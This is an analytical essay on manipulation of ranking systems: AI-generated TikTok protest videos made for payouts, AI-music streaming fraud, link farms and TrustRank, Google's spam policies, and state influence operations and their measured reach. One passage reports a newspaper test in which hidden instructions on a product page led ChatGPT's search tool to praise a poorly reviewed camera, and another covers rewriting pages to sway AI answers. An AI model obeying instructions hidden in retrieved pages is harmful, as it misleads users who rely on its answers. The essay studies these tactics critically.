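The Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es found 550 TikTok accounts that had posted more than 5,800 AI-generated videos of protests in 18 countries. The videos had received more than 89 million views, about 15,000 each on average, and a few had reached four million. They did not need fake followers to reach this audience. According to Maldita.es' *TikTok polarization industry* (2026), the accounts existed mainly to make money. One account supported both candidates in Chile's presidential election within a few hours.

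TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays creators for videos longer than a minute once they have 10,000 followers. A person who ran at least three of the accounts told Maldita.es that they chose countries by following the news, aimed to pass that threshold, and expected to earn $1,000 to $1,500 a month afterwards. The programme is open only to residents of eight countries, but operators can make an account appear to be in one of them. They can also sell accounts, at higher prices for those with more followers.

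The researchers could identify the videos because many creators had left the AI generators' watermarks in place. They also noticed similar usernames, shared profile pictures and identical creation dates, which suggested that the same people ran several accounts. They said in an interview for *How to Get Paid to Polarize on TikTok* (Hendrix, 2026) that they collected examples for about two months and didn't try to find every account.

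The ranking clearly rewarded some of this work. Maldita.es' *TikTok is financing polarization in Europe and elsewhere* (2026) reports that some accounts went from a handful of followers to more than 10,000 in a week, and that operators who had tried videos of babies got more views with videos of protests. Maldita.es concluded that TikTok's algorithm favours emotional political disinformation. That may be true, but the foundation did not compare these videos with genuine protest videos. People may have been more interested in a protest because it was in the news, in which case the system was working as designed.

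More than 60 of the 550 accounts had passed 10,000 followers, and several of these had recently started posting videos longer than a minute. The evidence that TikTok pays for such videos comes mainly from the operator's description. Still, the operators have a clear incentive, because TikTok offers to pay for part of what they hope to gain.

This gives TikTok a defence that doesn't depend on catching every account early. Its rules already exclude accounts that post misleading AI-generated content from the rewards programme. Checking each account carefully before its first payment would have meant examining about 60 accounts in this case instead of 5,800 videos. Such checks would give operators less reason to make the videos, even if most of their accounts stayed online.

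Sales of accounts would be harder to prevent. Indicator's *How much does a TikTok account cost* counted more than 2,000 accounts for sale in a single WhatsApp group over five months. Most sellers promised accounts that were ready to earn money, so prices depend partly on TikTok's rewards programme, but buyers could also use the accounts for scams or political influence. Operators are also adapting to checks on payments. In Brazil, self-described experts teach people how to obtain foreign tax IDs to claim higher rewards, according to Indicator's *TikTok's rewards program has incentivized a thriving marketplace for US accounts*.

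In July 2026, TikTok announced that it would test ways to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance and medicine (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*). Many of the accounts in the Maldita.es investigation would have fit that description.

### Attacks without a recognisable pattern

In all of these investigations, researchers found attackers who had made little effort to hide. The Turkish operators used the same kind of nonsense for at least seven years, presumably because it kept working. The Amazon sellers advertised in groups that researchers could join, and many of the TikTok creators didn't remove their watermarks. The counts are therefore minimums, and they may be of little use for understanding more careful attackers.

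Elmas also tested a detector that ignored the wording of tweets and looked only for sudden bursts. It found 98% of the attack tweets when it had every tweet about a trend, but 70% when it had only the public 1% sample. Anyone who wants to create a trend has to produce a burst, so a platform could use this method even against well-written posts.

Fraudsters can spread out fake music plays instead of producing them in bursts. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains that they used to play a few songs over and over, which made unknown musicians suspiciously popular. With AI-generated music, they can upload huge numbers of songs and play each one only a few thousand times. Spotify pays royalties only for tracks with at least 1,000 plays a year, which makes it more expensive to spread plays very thinly, but a few thousand plays per track are still enough to qualify.

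Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used this method from 2017 to 2024 and collected more than $8 million in royalties. He wrote to associates that they needed a great many songs quickly to get around the services' anti-fraud policies, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026). In April 2023, his bots played his songs 80.9 million times through YouTube Music family plans, while Taylor Swift's entire catalogue received 9.3 million plays through such plans. Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs* reports that he used up to 10,000 bots and hundreds of thousands of songs.

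If Smith had 200,000 songs on the service, each received about 400 plays that month, which would hardly stand out. The bots' listening was much more unusual. Even if all 10,000 bots were using YouTube Music, each played about 270 songs a day, or more than 13 hours of music at three minutes a song. The service could see how much each account played, but an outside researcher could at best have seen each song's play count. The public learned the scale of the fraud only when prosecutors described it.

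## Search engines against search optimisers

Streaming services reveal little about the fraud they find, but web search has a public record going back more than twenty years. Anyone can enter a query and see which pages come first. Google announces many of the changes it makes to fight search spam, and site owners complain publicly when they lose visitors.

### How a link farm raises a score

PageRank, the algorithm with which Google began, treats a link from one page to another as a recommendation. A recommendation counts for more if it comes from a page that has a high score and few other links. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give the formula for the score of a page p:

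r(p) = α × Σ r(q) / ω(q) + (1 − α) / N

The sum covers every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of links on q, and N is the number of pages on the web. With the usual α of 0.85, a page passes on 85% of its score, divided equally among the pages it links to. Every page also receives a small fixed amount.

In a web of three pages, A and B link to each other, C links to A, and no page links to C, so C's score is only the fixed amount. C's owner then sets up a link farm, a group of pages that exist only to link to a target. Ten farm pages more than double C's score. The score rises much further if C links to the farm pages instead of A, because the score it passes to them comes back.

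| Arrangement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link farm | 0.486 | 0.464 | 0.050 |
| Ten farm pages link to C | 0.413 | 0.362 | 0.110 |
| C also links back to the farm, and no longer to A | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.395 |

The farm pages hold the rest of the score. In the last arrangement, with k farm pages, C's score is

r(C) = (1 + αk) / ((1 + α) × N)

The average page scores 1/N, so a thousand farm pages give page C about 460 times the average score, and another thousand roughly double that. Empty pages cost almost nothing to create. Cheng and Friedman proved that an attacker can exploit symmetric formulas such as PageRank by adding identities.

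### Trust from vetted pages

Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed TrustRank, which changes one term of the PageRank formula. PageRank gives every page the same fixed amount of score, while TrustRank divides that total among a few "seed" pages that a person has checked. Trust then spreads from the seeds through links and weakens at each step. The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to spam.

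Suppose an expert checks A in the example and approves it. A's score becomes 0.54 and B's 0.46, while C and its farm get nothing, however many pages the farm has. But if B is a message board and C's owner posts a link there, B divides its trust between A and C. C's score rises to 0.31, while A's falls to 0.23. The farm still helps by returning C's trust to it, but one farm page does this as well as a million. The link to C has this much effect only because B has just two links. On a board with thousands, each link would pass on very little trust.

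Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They looked for seeds among sites whose links led to many others. Spam was common among these, partly because spammers had copied an entire web directory, so they kept only sites listed in a major directory. They examined 1,250 of these by hand and approved 178, each controlled by an identifiable organisation.

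The researchers then judged a separate sample of 748 sites, of which 135 were spam. They sorted all the sites by PageRank into twenty groups, each holding 5% of the total score. Spam made up almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest group and about half of those in the ninth and tenth. When they sorted the sites by TrustRank into groups of the same sizes, the top five contained almost no spam. Gyöngyi labelled the sites himself, after watching experts at work, so his judgements may have favoured the method.

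TrustRank put honest new sites at a disadvantage. More than 13 million sites had no links from other sites, and all of them scored zero unless they were seeds. A new site has to earn a link from a trusted one, much as a new rater has to earn influence under Resnick and Sami's limiter.

Under TrustRank, an optimiser gains nothing from extra pages but does gain from links on trusted pages, and in 2004 optimisers already had ways to get those links. They posted links on unmoderated message boards. They also built honey pots, which offered something useful, such as copies of software manuals, but contained hidden links to spam. People who linked to the manuals unknowingly passed trust to the spam.

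### Where optimisation becomes spam

Most search optimisation is not an attack. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) values the industry at $80 billion and cites a study in which 58% of more than 250,000 search results were certainly optimised. *Topical TrustRank*, a later refinement of TrustRank, distinguishes site owners who raise their rank by making better pages from those who manipulate the features the algorithm measures.

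*A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) divides spam into content spam, such as stuffing a page with popular search terms; link spam, such as building a link farm; and page-hiding spam, such as showing the search engine a different page from the one that visitors see.

Other cases depend on the owner's purpose, which a search engine can't observe. Google bans "doorway" pages, which people create to rank for particular searches and which lead visitors to a more useful page elsewhere. A plumber with a separate page for each town might look much like someone running doorway pages. Google also bans buying an expired domain and reusing it mainly to manipulate rankings.

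Google decides which optimisation counts as manipulation because nobody else is in a position to enforce a rule. It knows which signals it uses, it controls the ranking, and it may lose users if the results get worse. It also benefits from honest optimisation, since a clear title helps its software as well as its users, and it publishes advice for site owners. But site owners have some reason to distrust its judgement, because Google sells advertisements beside its results, and a business that loses its rank may have to buy the visitors it used to get free.

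### Panda, Penguin and SpamBrain

By 2010, some companies were producing huge numbers of shallow articles, each written to match a particular search. Google's Panda update of February 2011 lowered the rank of sites with a lot of this thin content. Penguin, in April 2012, did the same to sites that used spam links. Google said that Panda noticeably affected 11.8% of its queries, and Penguin about 3.1% of queries in English. These figures measure the share of searches whose results changed, not the share of spam that Google removed or whether people preferred the new results.

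If spam links lower a site's rank, a company can also harm a rival by buying such links to the rival's site, much as hostile accounts could block and report a stranger on Twitter. In 2016, Google changed Penguin to discount spam links instead of demoting whole sites. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026) quotes Google documentation that describes its link spam updates similarly. A site loses any benefit the links had given it, and removing them may not improve its rank. Discounting the links keeps false signals out of the ranking and, if it works, removes the incentive to buy them for a rival's site.

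Google also uses SpamBrain, a machine-learning system that it updates to recognise new kinds of spam. Google reported that SpamBrain detected 200 times as many spam sites in 2022 as when it started in 2018. The number could have grown because the detector improved or the web contained more spam. It doesn't show what share of spam Google removed, because it leaves out everything that SpamBrain missed.

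### A year of product reviews

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, measured from outside what these defences let through. They collected the top twenty results for 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They did this in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from late October until September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a simple research engine that matches words in a collection of 200 million popular pages.

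The researchers looked for affiliate links, which earn a page's owner a commission when a reader follows them to a shop. They also classified the sites that appeared most often in the results.

| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links | Spam sites among the most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|
| Startpage (Google) | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |
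| The page collection as a whole | 2.35% | not measured |

Bevendorff and colleagues write in their abstract that the majority of search results use affiliate marketing, but all of these figures are below half. The claim seems to apply only to high-ranking reviews. They did not measure the share of optimised pages directly, but cite an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use some optimisation.

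An affiliate link doesn't prove that a page is spam, since careful reviewers use them too. A search for reviews should also return a higher share of pages with affiliate links than a general collection contains. ChatNoir is a fairer comparison because it answered the same queries, but only 39% of its results were reviews, compared with 54% of Startpage's, so fewer of its pages were likely to have affiliate links.

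Pages nearer the top of the commercial engines' results were, on average, longer and more repetitive, and had more affiliate links. Padding would be a natural response to a ranking that penalises thin pages, but the study doesn't test whether Panda caused it. These averages can't predict the rank of any one page.

Google made eleven substantial updates during the period. Spam sites often disappeared immediately or within two weeks of an update, and the most link-heavy pages in Google's results carried fewer affiliate links after updates in September, February and April. Between updates, pages with affiliate links gradually recovered. Bing's most link-heavy pages lost almost 70% of their links between February and August 2023, but they had started with many more than Google's. The researchers couldn't tell whether Bing had acted itself or benefited when Google's updates drove spam sites out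 of business. The vocabulary of the results became more repetitive on all the engines over the year.

Bevendorff and colleagues' data fit a stalemate between search engines and spammers better than a defeat for the search engines. They write in their introduction that search engines seem to be losing, but later in the paper they call a constant struggle the most likely explanation. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, which Google's search liaison stressed in a reply that Search Engine Roundtable published.

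A Google spokesperson also told Fortune (2024) that the study looked narrowly at product reviews and did not reflect the overall quality of search. The results are limited in this way, as the researchers chose reviews because they considered them particularly vulnerable. But spammers target queries that can earn them commissions, and nobody has a reason to manipulate most of the billions of queries people make. An average over all of them would hide much of the spammers' effect.

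*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), a later study of a different set of queries, reports that three core updates (broad changes to the ranking) and two spam updates did not have a large effect on the average quality of the sites that Google returned. Yet only 36% of the addresses returned for a query in October 2023 came back for the same query in March 2024. The study didn't track affiliate spam, so it doesn't repeat the earlier one, and its averages may hide improvements for particular queries.

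### Rented reputations

Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced three spam policies. One bans scaled content abuse, which means mass-producing unhelpful pages to gain rank, whether people or AI write them. The others concern expired domains and site reputation abuse, in which an outside company publishes material on a trusted site to exploit the site's rank. Google's *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* gives the example of payday-loan reviews on an educational website. TrustRank would have trouble with such pages because other sites' links to the educational website are genuine.

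Google later said that its changes that spring had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. Unlike the figures for Panda and Penguin, this one refers to how much bad content remains. But Google both defined "low-quality" and measured the result itself.

Some spammers exploit a reputable site without paying it, by getting it to repeat their advertising text, for instance on its search page. Search engines then list that page. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) counted 6.9 million of these texts on Google in November 2022 and 5.1 million a year later. The number of different contact details in them rose from about 20,000 to 32,000, so more advertisers may have been using the method. On Bing, the number of texts fell from about 459,000 to 672, which suggests that a search engine can largely stop this kind of spam. The counts don't show how many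 people saw the texts.

Google enforced the reputation policy by manual action, in which a reviewer decides that part of a site has broken the rule and Google lowers that part's rank. PPC Land's *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (2026) reports that Forbes removed its coupon directory in May 2024, and that Forbes Advisor lost much of its ranking that September. That November, Google dropped an exception for sites that supervised the outside material. It also prepared for companies to move the material to another established site, which may break the rule there too, according to Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024).

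Optimisers can also use a search engine's own procedures against their critics. In March 2026, a *Press Gazette* investigation into Clickout Media disappeared from Google after a false copyright complaint. Google restored it the next day. PPC Land reports that the case involved gambling links on news sites that had changed hands.

### The European case

Google began to penalise many European sites under its site reputation abuse policy in January 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025). News publishers had been objecting to the policy for some time. Stanciuc explains in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (2026) that publishers ordinarily earn income from sponsored sections and affiliate reviews, and that a manual action could remove such content from search almost overnight.

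The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's search spam policy in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest technology companies and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The Commission regarded hosting commercial partners' content as a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money, according to Business Standard's *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026). Google called the investigation misguided but offered to change the policy.

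Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that, as of 30 August 2026, manual actions under this policy no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate the affected section from the rest of the site in its systems, so that over time the section ranks independently. The Commission welcomed the change and said it would monitor how Google applies the revised policy, according to Mint's *Google changes Europe spam policy as EU fine could reach 10%*. PPC Land notes that Google's announcement does not mention an end to the investigation.

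Ranking a section separately from its host site might work nearly as well as demoting it. A coupon page that ranked only because a newspaper hosted it would lose that advantage, while a useful page could keep its place. Separation would also spare reviewers from judging a publisher's motives. But Google said only that it "may" separate a section and gave no timetable, so some rented pages could keep their rank in Europe for a long time.

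Since the change, the same page can rank differently in Dublin and London. Comparing its rankings in the two cities over several months would help researchers see how much a manual action achieves.

### Spam updates in 2026

Google completed four spam updates between March and October 2026. The first took less than a day, the next two took two to three days each, and the last took almost fourteen, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Completes September 2026 Spam Update After Nearly 14 Days* (2026). Google didn't announce what the last update addressed. It also declined to tell Search Engine Roundtable what share of searches the update affected, though it had volunteered that figure for its earlier Panda and Penguin updates.

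Diib, an analytics company, compared visits to 32,569 websites during the first three days of that update with visits a week earlier. The share of visits that came from unpaid Google results fell by half or more for 10% of the sites, compared with 5% of sites in the earlier period. Diib couldn't tell which sites Google had identified as spam, so the update may have removed a lot of spam, hurt many honest sites, or done both.

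Outside measurement has also become less reliable. Companies track rankings by sending Google automated searches. Search Engine Journal reports that from 26 September many of their tools showed sudden changes that people using Google did not see. *User First Intelligence* (2026), a paper on search analytics that relied partly on AI agents, cites trade-press reports that Google has been sending altered results to suspected trackers. One tracker found them in 8% of the pages it collected, and Ahrefs, which sells such tools, put the share at 5% to 20%, depending on the provider. Anyone repeating Bevendorff and colleagues' study today using the same method would have to check that they were getting the results real users see.

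### Pages written for AI-generated answers

Google and several chatbots now answer questions by retrieving web pages and having a language model write a reply based on them. To influence the reply, an optimiser has to get a page retrieved, which is mostly ordinary search optimisation, and then get the model to use it.

In December 2024, the *Guardian* tested whether a web page could mislead ChatGPT's search tool, using an invented product page for a camera. When the page contained hidden instructions to give a favourable review, ChatGPT praised the camera even if the visible reviews were bad. The journalists had given ChatGPT the page's address, so they did not test whether the page could have outranked its competitors in a search.

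Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues measured the second step more systematically in *GEO* (2024), using 10,000 queries. They built a system that answered each query from a handful of web pages. They then rewrote one of the pages and measured how prominently the answer used it. Adding quotations, statistics and references increased a page's prominence by up to 40%, while repeating search terms, one of the oldest forms of content spam, did little or nothing. The pages had already passed the retrieval step. The advantage would probably shrink if every competitor made the same changes.

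Their result also makes optimisation harder to distinguish from spam. A relevant statistic makes a page more useful, but an invented one might influence the model just as much. Google could treat the two pages differently under its policies only if somebody checked the number.

Neither test measured how often such pages change the answers the public receives. To measure that, researchers would need a representative sample of real questions, the answers people got, and the pages behind those answers. They would also need to estimate what the answers would have been without the optimised pages, and how many people believed the answers they got. People can skip a suspicious site in a list of results, but it is harder for them to notice that one claim in a written answer came from a page its owner wrote for the model.

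## State-linked influence operations and their reach

Researchers use the term "influence operation" for a campaign that tries to sway public or political debate while hiding who runs it. State-linked operators usually have this aim, whereas most search spammers want customers. Much of what the public knows about influence operations comes from takedown reports, in which a platform describes the networks of accounts it has removed.

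### What a takedown report contains

A typical entry in Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) gives the number of YouTube channels Google closed, the language of their videos, the side they took and often a country, but no entry gives views, subscribers or how long the channels had been online. In April 2026, for example, Google closed 13 channels linked to Argentina that supported a candidate in Colombia's presidential election. The largest entries concern a network linked to China, which lost 1,763 channels in April, 5,090 in May and 2,320 in June.

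A channel's link to a country does not necessarily involve that country's government. The bulletin also lists 157 channels linked to the United States that supported one American party against another, and 45 linked to Denmark that supported the European Union. Dozens of entries give no country of origin.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) mainly covers the first half of 2026 and describes some operations at length. Meta removes foreign and domestic networks that use false identities to mislead people, regardless of what they post. By its count, networks from 81 countries have targeted at least 135 countries. The report's summary gives no audience figures for any influence operation. It does give them for Meta's own messages to young people connected to terrorist accounts, which reached about 130,000 of them in Pakistan, so Meta can evidently measure how many people see content.

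Platforms rely mostly on technical records to work out who runs a network. DiResta, who analysed takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, lists internet addresses, login patterns, device details and connections among accounts. These records may give a platform confidence that somebody ran a network from China, but they don't always show who it was or whether the Chinese government gave the orders.

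Outsiders have to work from what the accounts post and how they behave. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) identified accounts belonging to Operation Overload, a Russian operation also known as Matryoshka, by their creation dates, stolen media logos, AI-generated voices and contact with suspected bots. Maristany de las Casas (2026), in *An old dog with no new tricks*, describes a Spanish-language Matryoshka post that mistakenly called Germany's FDP party "SvDP", its initials in Russian. The mistake suggests that somebody translated the text from Russian, but it doesn't show who employed them.

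### Accounts, followers and people

The number of accounts a platform removes is a poor guide to how many people saw them. In one fraud case, Meta acted against about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, far more than most influence operations use. Most were dormant, so together they can have had very little audience. Meta believes the owner was storing them until they were old enough to look trustworthy.

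TikTok's reports on covert networks also give the number of followers. The Costa Rican newspaper Diario Extra quotes several of these figures, which are the basis for the last column of the table.

| Network | Accounts | Followers | Followers per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run from Togo, against French policy in West Africa | 129 | 6,581,841 | 51,000 |
| Aimed at Moldova's government | almost 1,000 | over 7.4 million | over 7,400 |
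| In Germany, for the AfD party | 40 | 213,345 | 5,300 |
| In Thailand | 398 | 709,570 | 1,800 |
| Run from Ukraine | 28,713 | over 300,000 | about 10 |

The network run from Ukraine had more than 200 times as many accounts as the one run from Togo, but only about a twentieth of the followers. Follower counts may also overstate or understate reach. TikTok believes the network aimed at Moldova worked through an engagement vendor, so many of its followers may have been fake. But TikTok also shows videos to people who don't follow the accounts that post them, so a network's audience could be larger than its following.

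X disclosed even less in August 2026, when it announced that it had found a farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese bot accounts. The 200 accounts mentioned earlier, which complained about AI data centres, made up about 0.1% of the farm, and some of them posted cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X did not disclose who ran the accounts, what ties they had to China, how many people they reached or what the rest of the farm was doing.

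The effect of those 200 accounts would be hard to measure even with better figures, because plenty of Americans were already making the same complaints. TechRadar notes that data supports many of those complaints. OpenAI had described a similar campaign in June, after banning a group of probably Chinese accounts that used ChatGPT to write material against data centres. Two disclosures in one summer suggest that Chinese operators are interested in the subject, but neither shows that they changed anybody's mind.

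### The Breakout Scale

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposes a way to compare influence operations without relying on totals. Its example of a misleading total is the 126 million American Facebook users who, according to news reports, could have seen posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg organisation that ran fake American accounts. The figure shows that the operation was large, but it doesn't show how often each person saw a post, and it leaves out Twitter, Instagram and YouTube.

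Nimmo asks whether a message spreads from where the operator planted it into new communities. Researchers can observe this while an operation is still running.

| Category | How far the message has spread | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died out within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading on any | The pro-China network Spamouflage Dragon |
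| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media | Tweets by two Internet Research Agency accounts in a *Los Angeles Times* article |
| Five | Celebrities or leading politicians | Donald Trump's 2016 claim that Google was hiding bad news about Hillary Clinton, which Russian state media had helped spread |
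| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The theft and leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016, which led senior officials to resign |

A high category doesn't always mean a large audience. In May 2016, the Internet Research Agency secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged one side to bring guns. That puts the operation in Category Six, although fewer than a dozen people joined one side and about 60 joined the other. From Category Four upwards, journalists, celebrities and officials spread much of the content, so a high category doesn't necessarily mean that a recommender system performed badly.

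The scale also fits some newer operations poorly. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns meant to go viral but works less well for those that try to build relationships and join communities. A persona that slowly wins the trust of fifty people, for example, might never leave Category One. The paper cites a 2025 case in which Anthropic found a business using its Claude model to run fake personas for political clients.

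### Operations that few people saw

Spamouflage Dragon, which Google calls Dragonbridge, is the most prolific influence operation Google tracks. Google's *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022* and Butler's (2024) *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024* give unusually detailed figures for its YouTube channels.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
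| Channels closed | 53,177 | over 57,000 |
| Channels with no subscribers | 58% | 80% |
| Videos with no views | 42% | 30% |
| Videos with fewer than 100 views | 83% | over 65% |

Google concludes from both years' figures that the network had practically no real audience. Most of its videos showed animals, food or scenery and had no political message. The little engagement they received, including comments, came almost entirely from other Dragonbridge accounts.

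That conclusion is probably right, but the published figures aren't enough to establish it. The share of videos with at least 100 views rose from 17% in 2022 to almost 35% in 2023. Google removed more than 900,000 videos in 2023, so around 300,000 of them had at least 100 views each, for a total of at least roughly 30 million views. Many of these views may have come from the network itself. Butler doesn't give the number of real viewers or the audience of the most popular videos, and in a network this large, a few popular videos could account for most of the real audience.

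Shortly before the 2022 US midterm elections, Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six networks that it had connected to China and Iran. DiResta reports that 592,333 of the networks' 705,864 tweets, or 84%, received no likes, while the most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements. The researchers concluded that the networks had largely failed to reach a meaningful audience.

Matryoshka makes fake news videos that carry the logos of real media organisations and tags newsrooms and fact-checkers in its posts. ISD studied roughly 300 of its accounts from the second quarter of 2025. X had removed 73% of the posts in the sample, up from 20% in the previous quarter, while TikTok and Bluesky had each removed more than 90%. The remaining posts had attracted few real users. On Bluesky, where ISD found no bot activity, posts averaged less than one like.

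View counts are almost worthless as a measure of Matryoshka's reach, and a takedown report that listed total views would make the operation look successful. One TikTok account had nearly 300,000 views, but ISD thinks bots produced most or all of the operation's engagement on TikTok and X. Some of the operation's TikTok accounts had more likes than views. Maristany de las Casas watched one post on X go from nine views to 114,600 in a few minutes. Another post, from an account with two followers, had 110,200 views and no comments.

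Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 US election campaign and collected the posts in their timelines. They counted potential exposure, since a post in a timeline may go unread.

One per cent of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Based on the study's totals, these 15 or so people averaged more than 30,000 Russian posts each in their timelines over about eight months, while the least exposed 90% averaged about ten. Because the 70% figure depends on so few people, it might have been noticeably different in another sample. But in the last month of the campaign, the median respondent had no Russian posts in their timeline.

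In that last month, the average respondent had about four posts a day from Russian accounts, a figure inflated by those few people, compared with 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. Most of these Republicans presumably supported Trump already, so the Russian accounts had few votes to win among them.

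Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian Twitter campaign and changes in people's opinions, political polarization or voting. This is good evidence against a large direct effect, but weaker evidence against small effects, which a survey of this size could miss. The study doesn't cover Facebook or the stolen emails, and it wouldn't detect influence on people who came across the Russian accounts' claims in a newspaper.

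Few respondents followed the Russian accounts. Most exposure to their posts came through retweets by ordinary accounts that respondents did follow, and by election day retweets made up 75% to 80% of exposure. Twitter's software was therefore distributing what real users had chosen to share, and removing fake likes would have done little to stop it.

### When the ranking carried the posts

Troll farms, organised groups that post provocative material under false pretences, can reach large audiences on Facebook. An internal Facebook study from October 2019, which *MIT Technology Review* reported on in 2021, found that their pages were reaching about 140 million Americans a month. Of those people, 75%, or roughly 105 million, had never followed any of the pages.

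The study attributed this to Facebook's ranking, which favoured posts that drew a lot of engagement. Some people will also have seen a post because a friend commented on or shared it, so the recommender doesn't account for all of the 75%. The monthly figure also counts someone who saw one post the same as someone who saw hundreds.

Facebook replied that it was already investigating these networks when the study was written. It said it had since set up teams, introduced new policies and taken aggressive action against foreign and domestic groups, and that it published the results every quarter. This reply addresses the removal of networks, but the study's main criticism was that the ranking gave them their audience. Even if a company removed every network it found, its ranking could still give new ones an audience.

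Many of the pages were based in Kosovo and North Macedonia, and their owners were probably more interested in advertising money than in politics. The study therefore doesn't measure what a government achieved. But ranking doesn't depend on why somebody posts, so a government that learned to make equally popular pages could have reached people the same way.

TikTok's figures for the network run from Togo support the same conclusion. Its 129 accounts imitated news programmes and averaged 51,000 followers each, far more than typical spam accounts attract. Without view counts, it is impossible to tell how many of these followers found the accounts through recommendations. TikTok's recommendations are also central to the dispute over Romania's annulled 2024 presidential election.

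### Who checks the platforms' accounts

For some years, outside researchers could check what platforms said about these networks, often using removed posts that the platforms gave them. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024. DiResta argues that this work mattered because outsiders can follow an operation across services, while a platform sees only its own. Researchers sometimes disagreed with a platform's attribution, and sometimes found that an alarming network had hardly any audience. In her view, the United States has dismantled much of this capacity, and X's announcement about its 200,000 bots shows the lack of outside checking.

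Sarah Rogers, the US under secretary of state for public diplomacy, has accused the State Department's former Global Engagement Center of taking part in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election through a research partnership that DiResta helped run. Rogers welcomed X's announcement as a move towards exposing and answering propaganda. DiResta replies that the researchers had been exposing it all along. She adds that the centre sent the partnership 15 relevant tips, that the partnership passed on nine, and that none of them asked for anything to be taken down.

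DiResta is defending her own work, and Rogers is defending her government's policy. They disagree mostly about whether officials should have any part in flagging posts. That is a reasonable concern when the posts may come from citizens, but the dispute has little bearing on whether X should let researchers examine fake accounts it has already chosen to suspend.

Publicity can also help an influence operation. ISD recommended in 2025 that researchers report on Matryoshka only if it won real engagement, changed its tactics or revealed patterns that would help people detect it. Its operators appear to want headlines that exaggerate its influence, and frequent reports on a campaign with no audience can give it one. This supports careful publication more than secrecy, since someone has to see the data to know that the audience is small.

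### Good defences or poor operators

Low reach could mean that platforms defend themselves well or that the operators are bad at their job. The number of views a post receives is roughly

views = views per hour it would naturally earn × share left after any demotion × hours online

Suppose a platform removes two videos that have 90 views each. The first got its views in one hour, and the second took 90 hours. Google's statistics would count both among videos with fewer than 100 views, even though quick removal limited the first video's reach while the second attracted little interest.

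The removal figures for Matryoshka suggest that the defences worked, at least on TikTok and Bluesky. TikTok's result is striking because NATO StratCom COE found that the company removed only a small share of the accounts that delivered purchased engagement. TikTok may put more effort into finding a known political operation than into finding vendors' accounts, as platforms have claimed to do. ISD also raises the less flattering possibility that Matryoshka had become predictable enough to trigger automatic moderation.

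Meta says its defences have changed the behaviour of Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian operation it tracks. The people behind it still run a mass advertising campaign in France, Germany and Hungary, but after years of pressure they have added smaller and more varied campaigns aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States. Meta also writes that disruption makes such operations more expensive but rarely ends them.

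A lot of evidence points to poor work by the operators. Dragonbridge used garbled audio and bad translations, and left placeholder text in one video. Google names low quality as a likely reason for Dragonbridge's small audience. In Matryoshka's campaign against German parties in the summer of 2026, Maristany de las Casas counted 269 posts, of which seven were in German. Some posts attacked the wrong candidate or put a politician in the wrong party. The operators posted only from Monday to Friday.

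A small part of the Dragonbridge network posed as Americans, copied posts from real users and joined "follow trains", in which accounts agree to follow one another. According to Butler, these accounts got more engagement from apparently real people than the rest of the network did, mainly on X. These better tactics seem to have increased engagement, though X's defences may also have been weaker than YouTube's.

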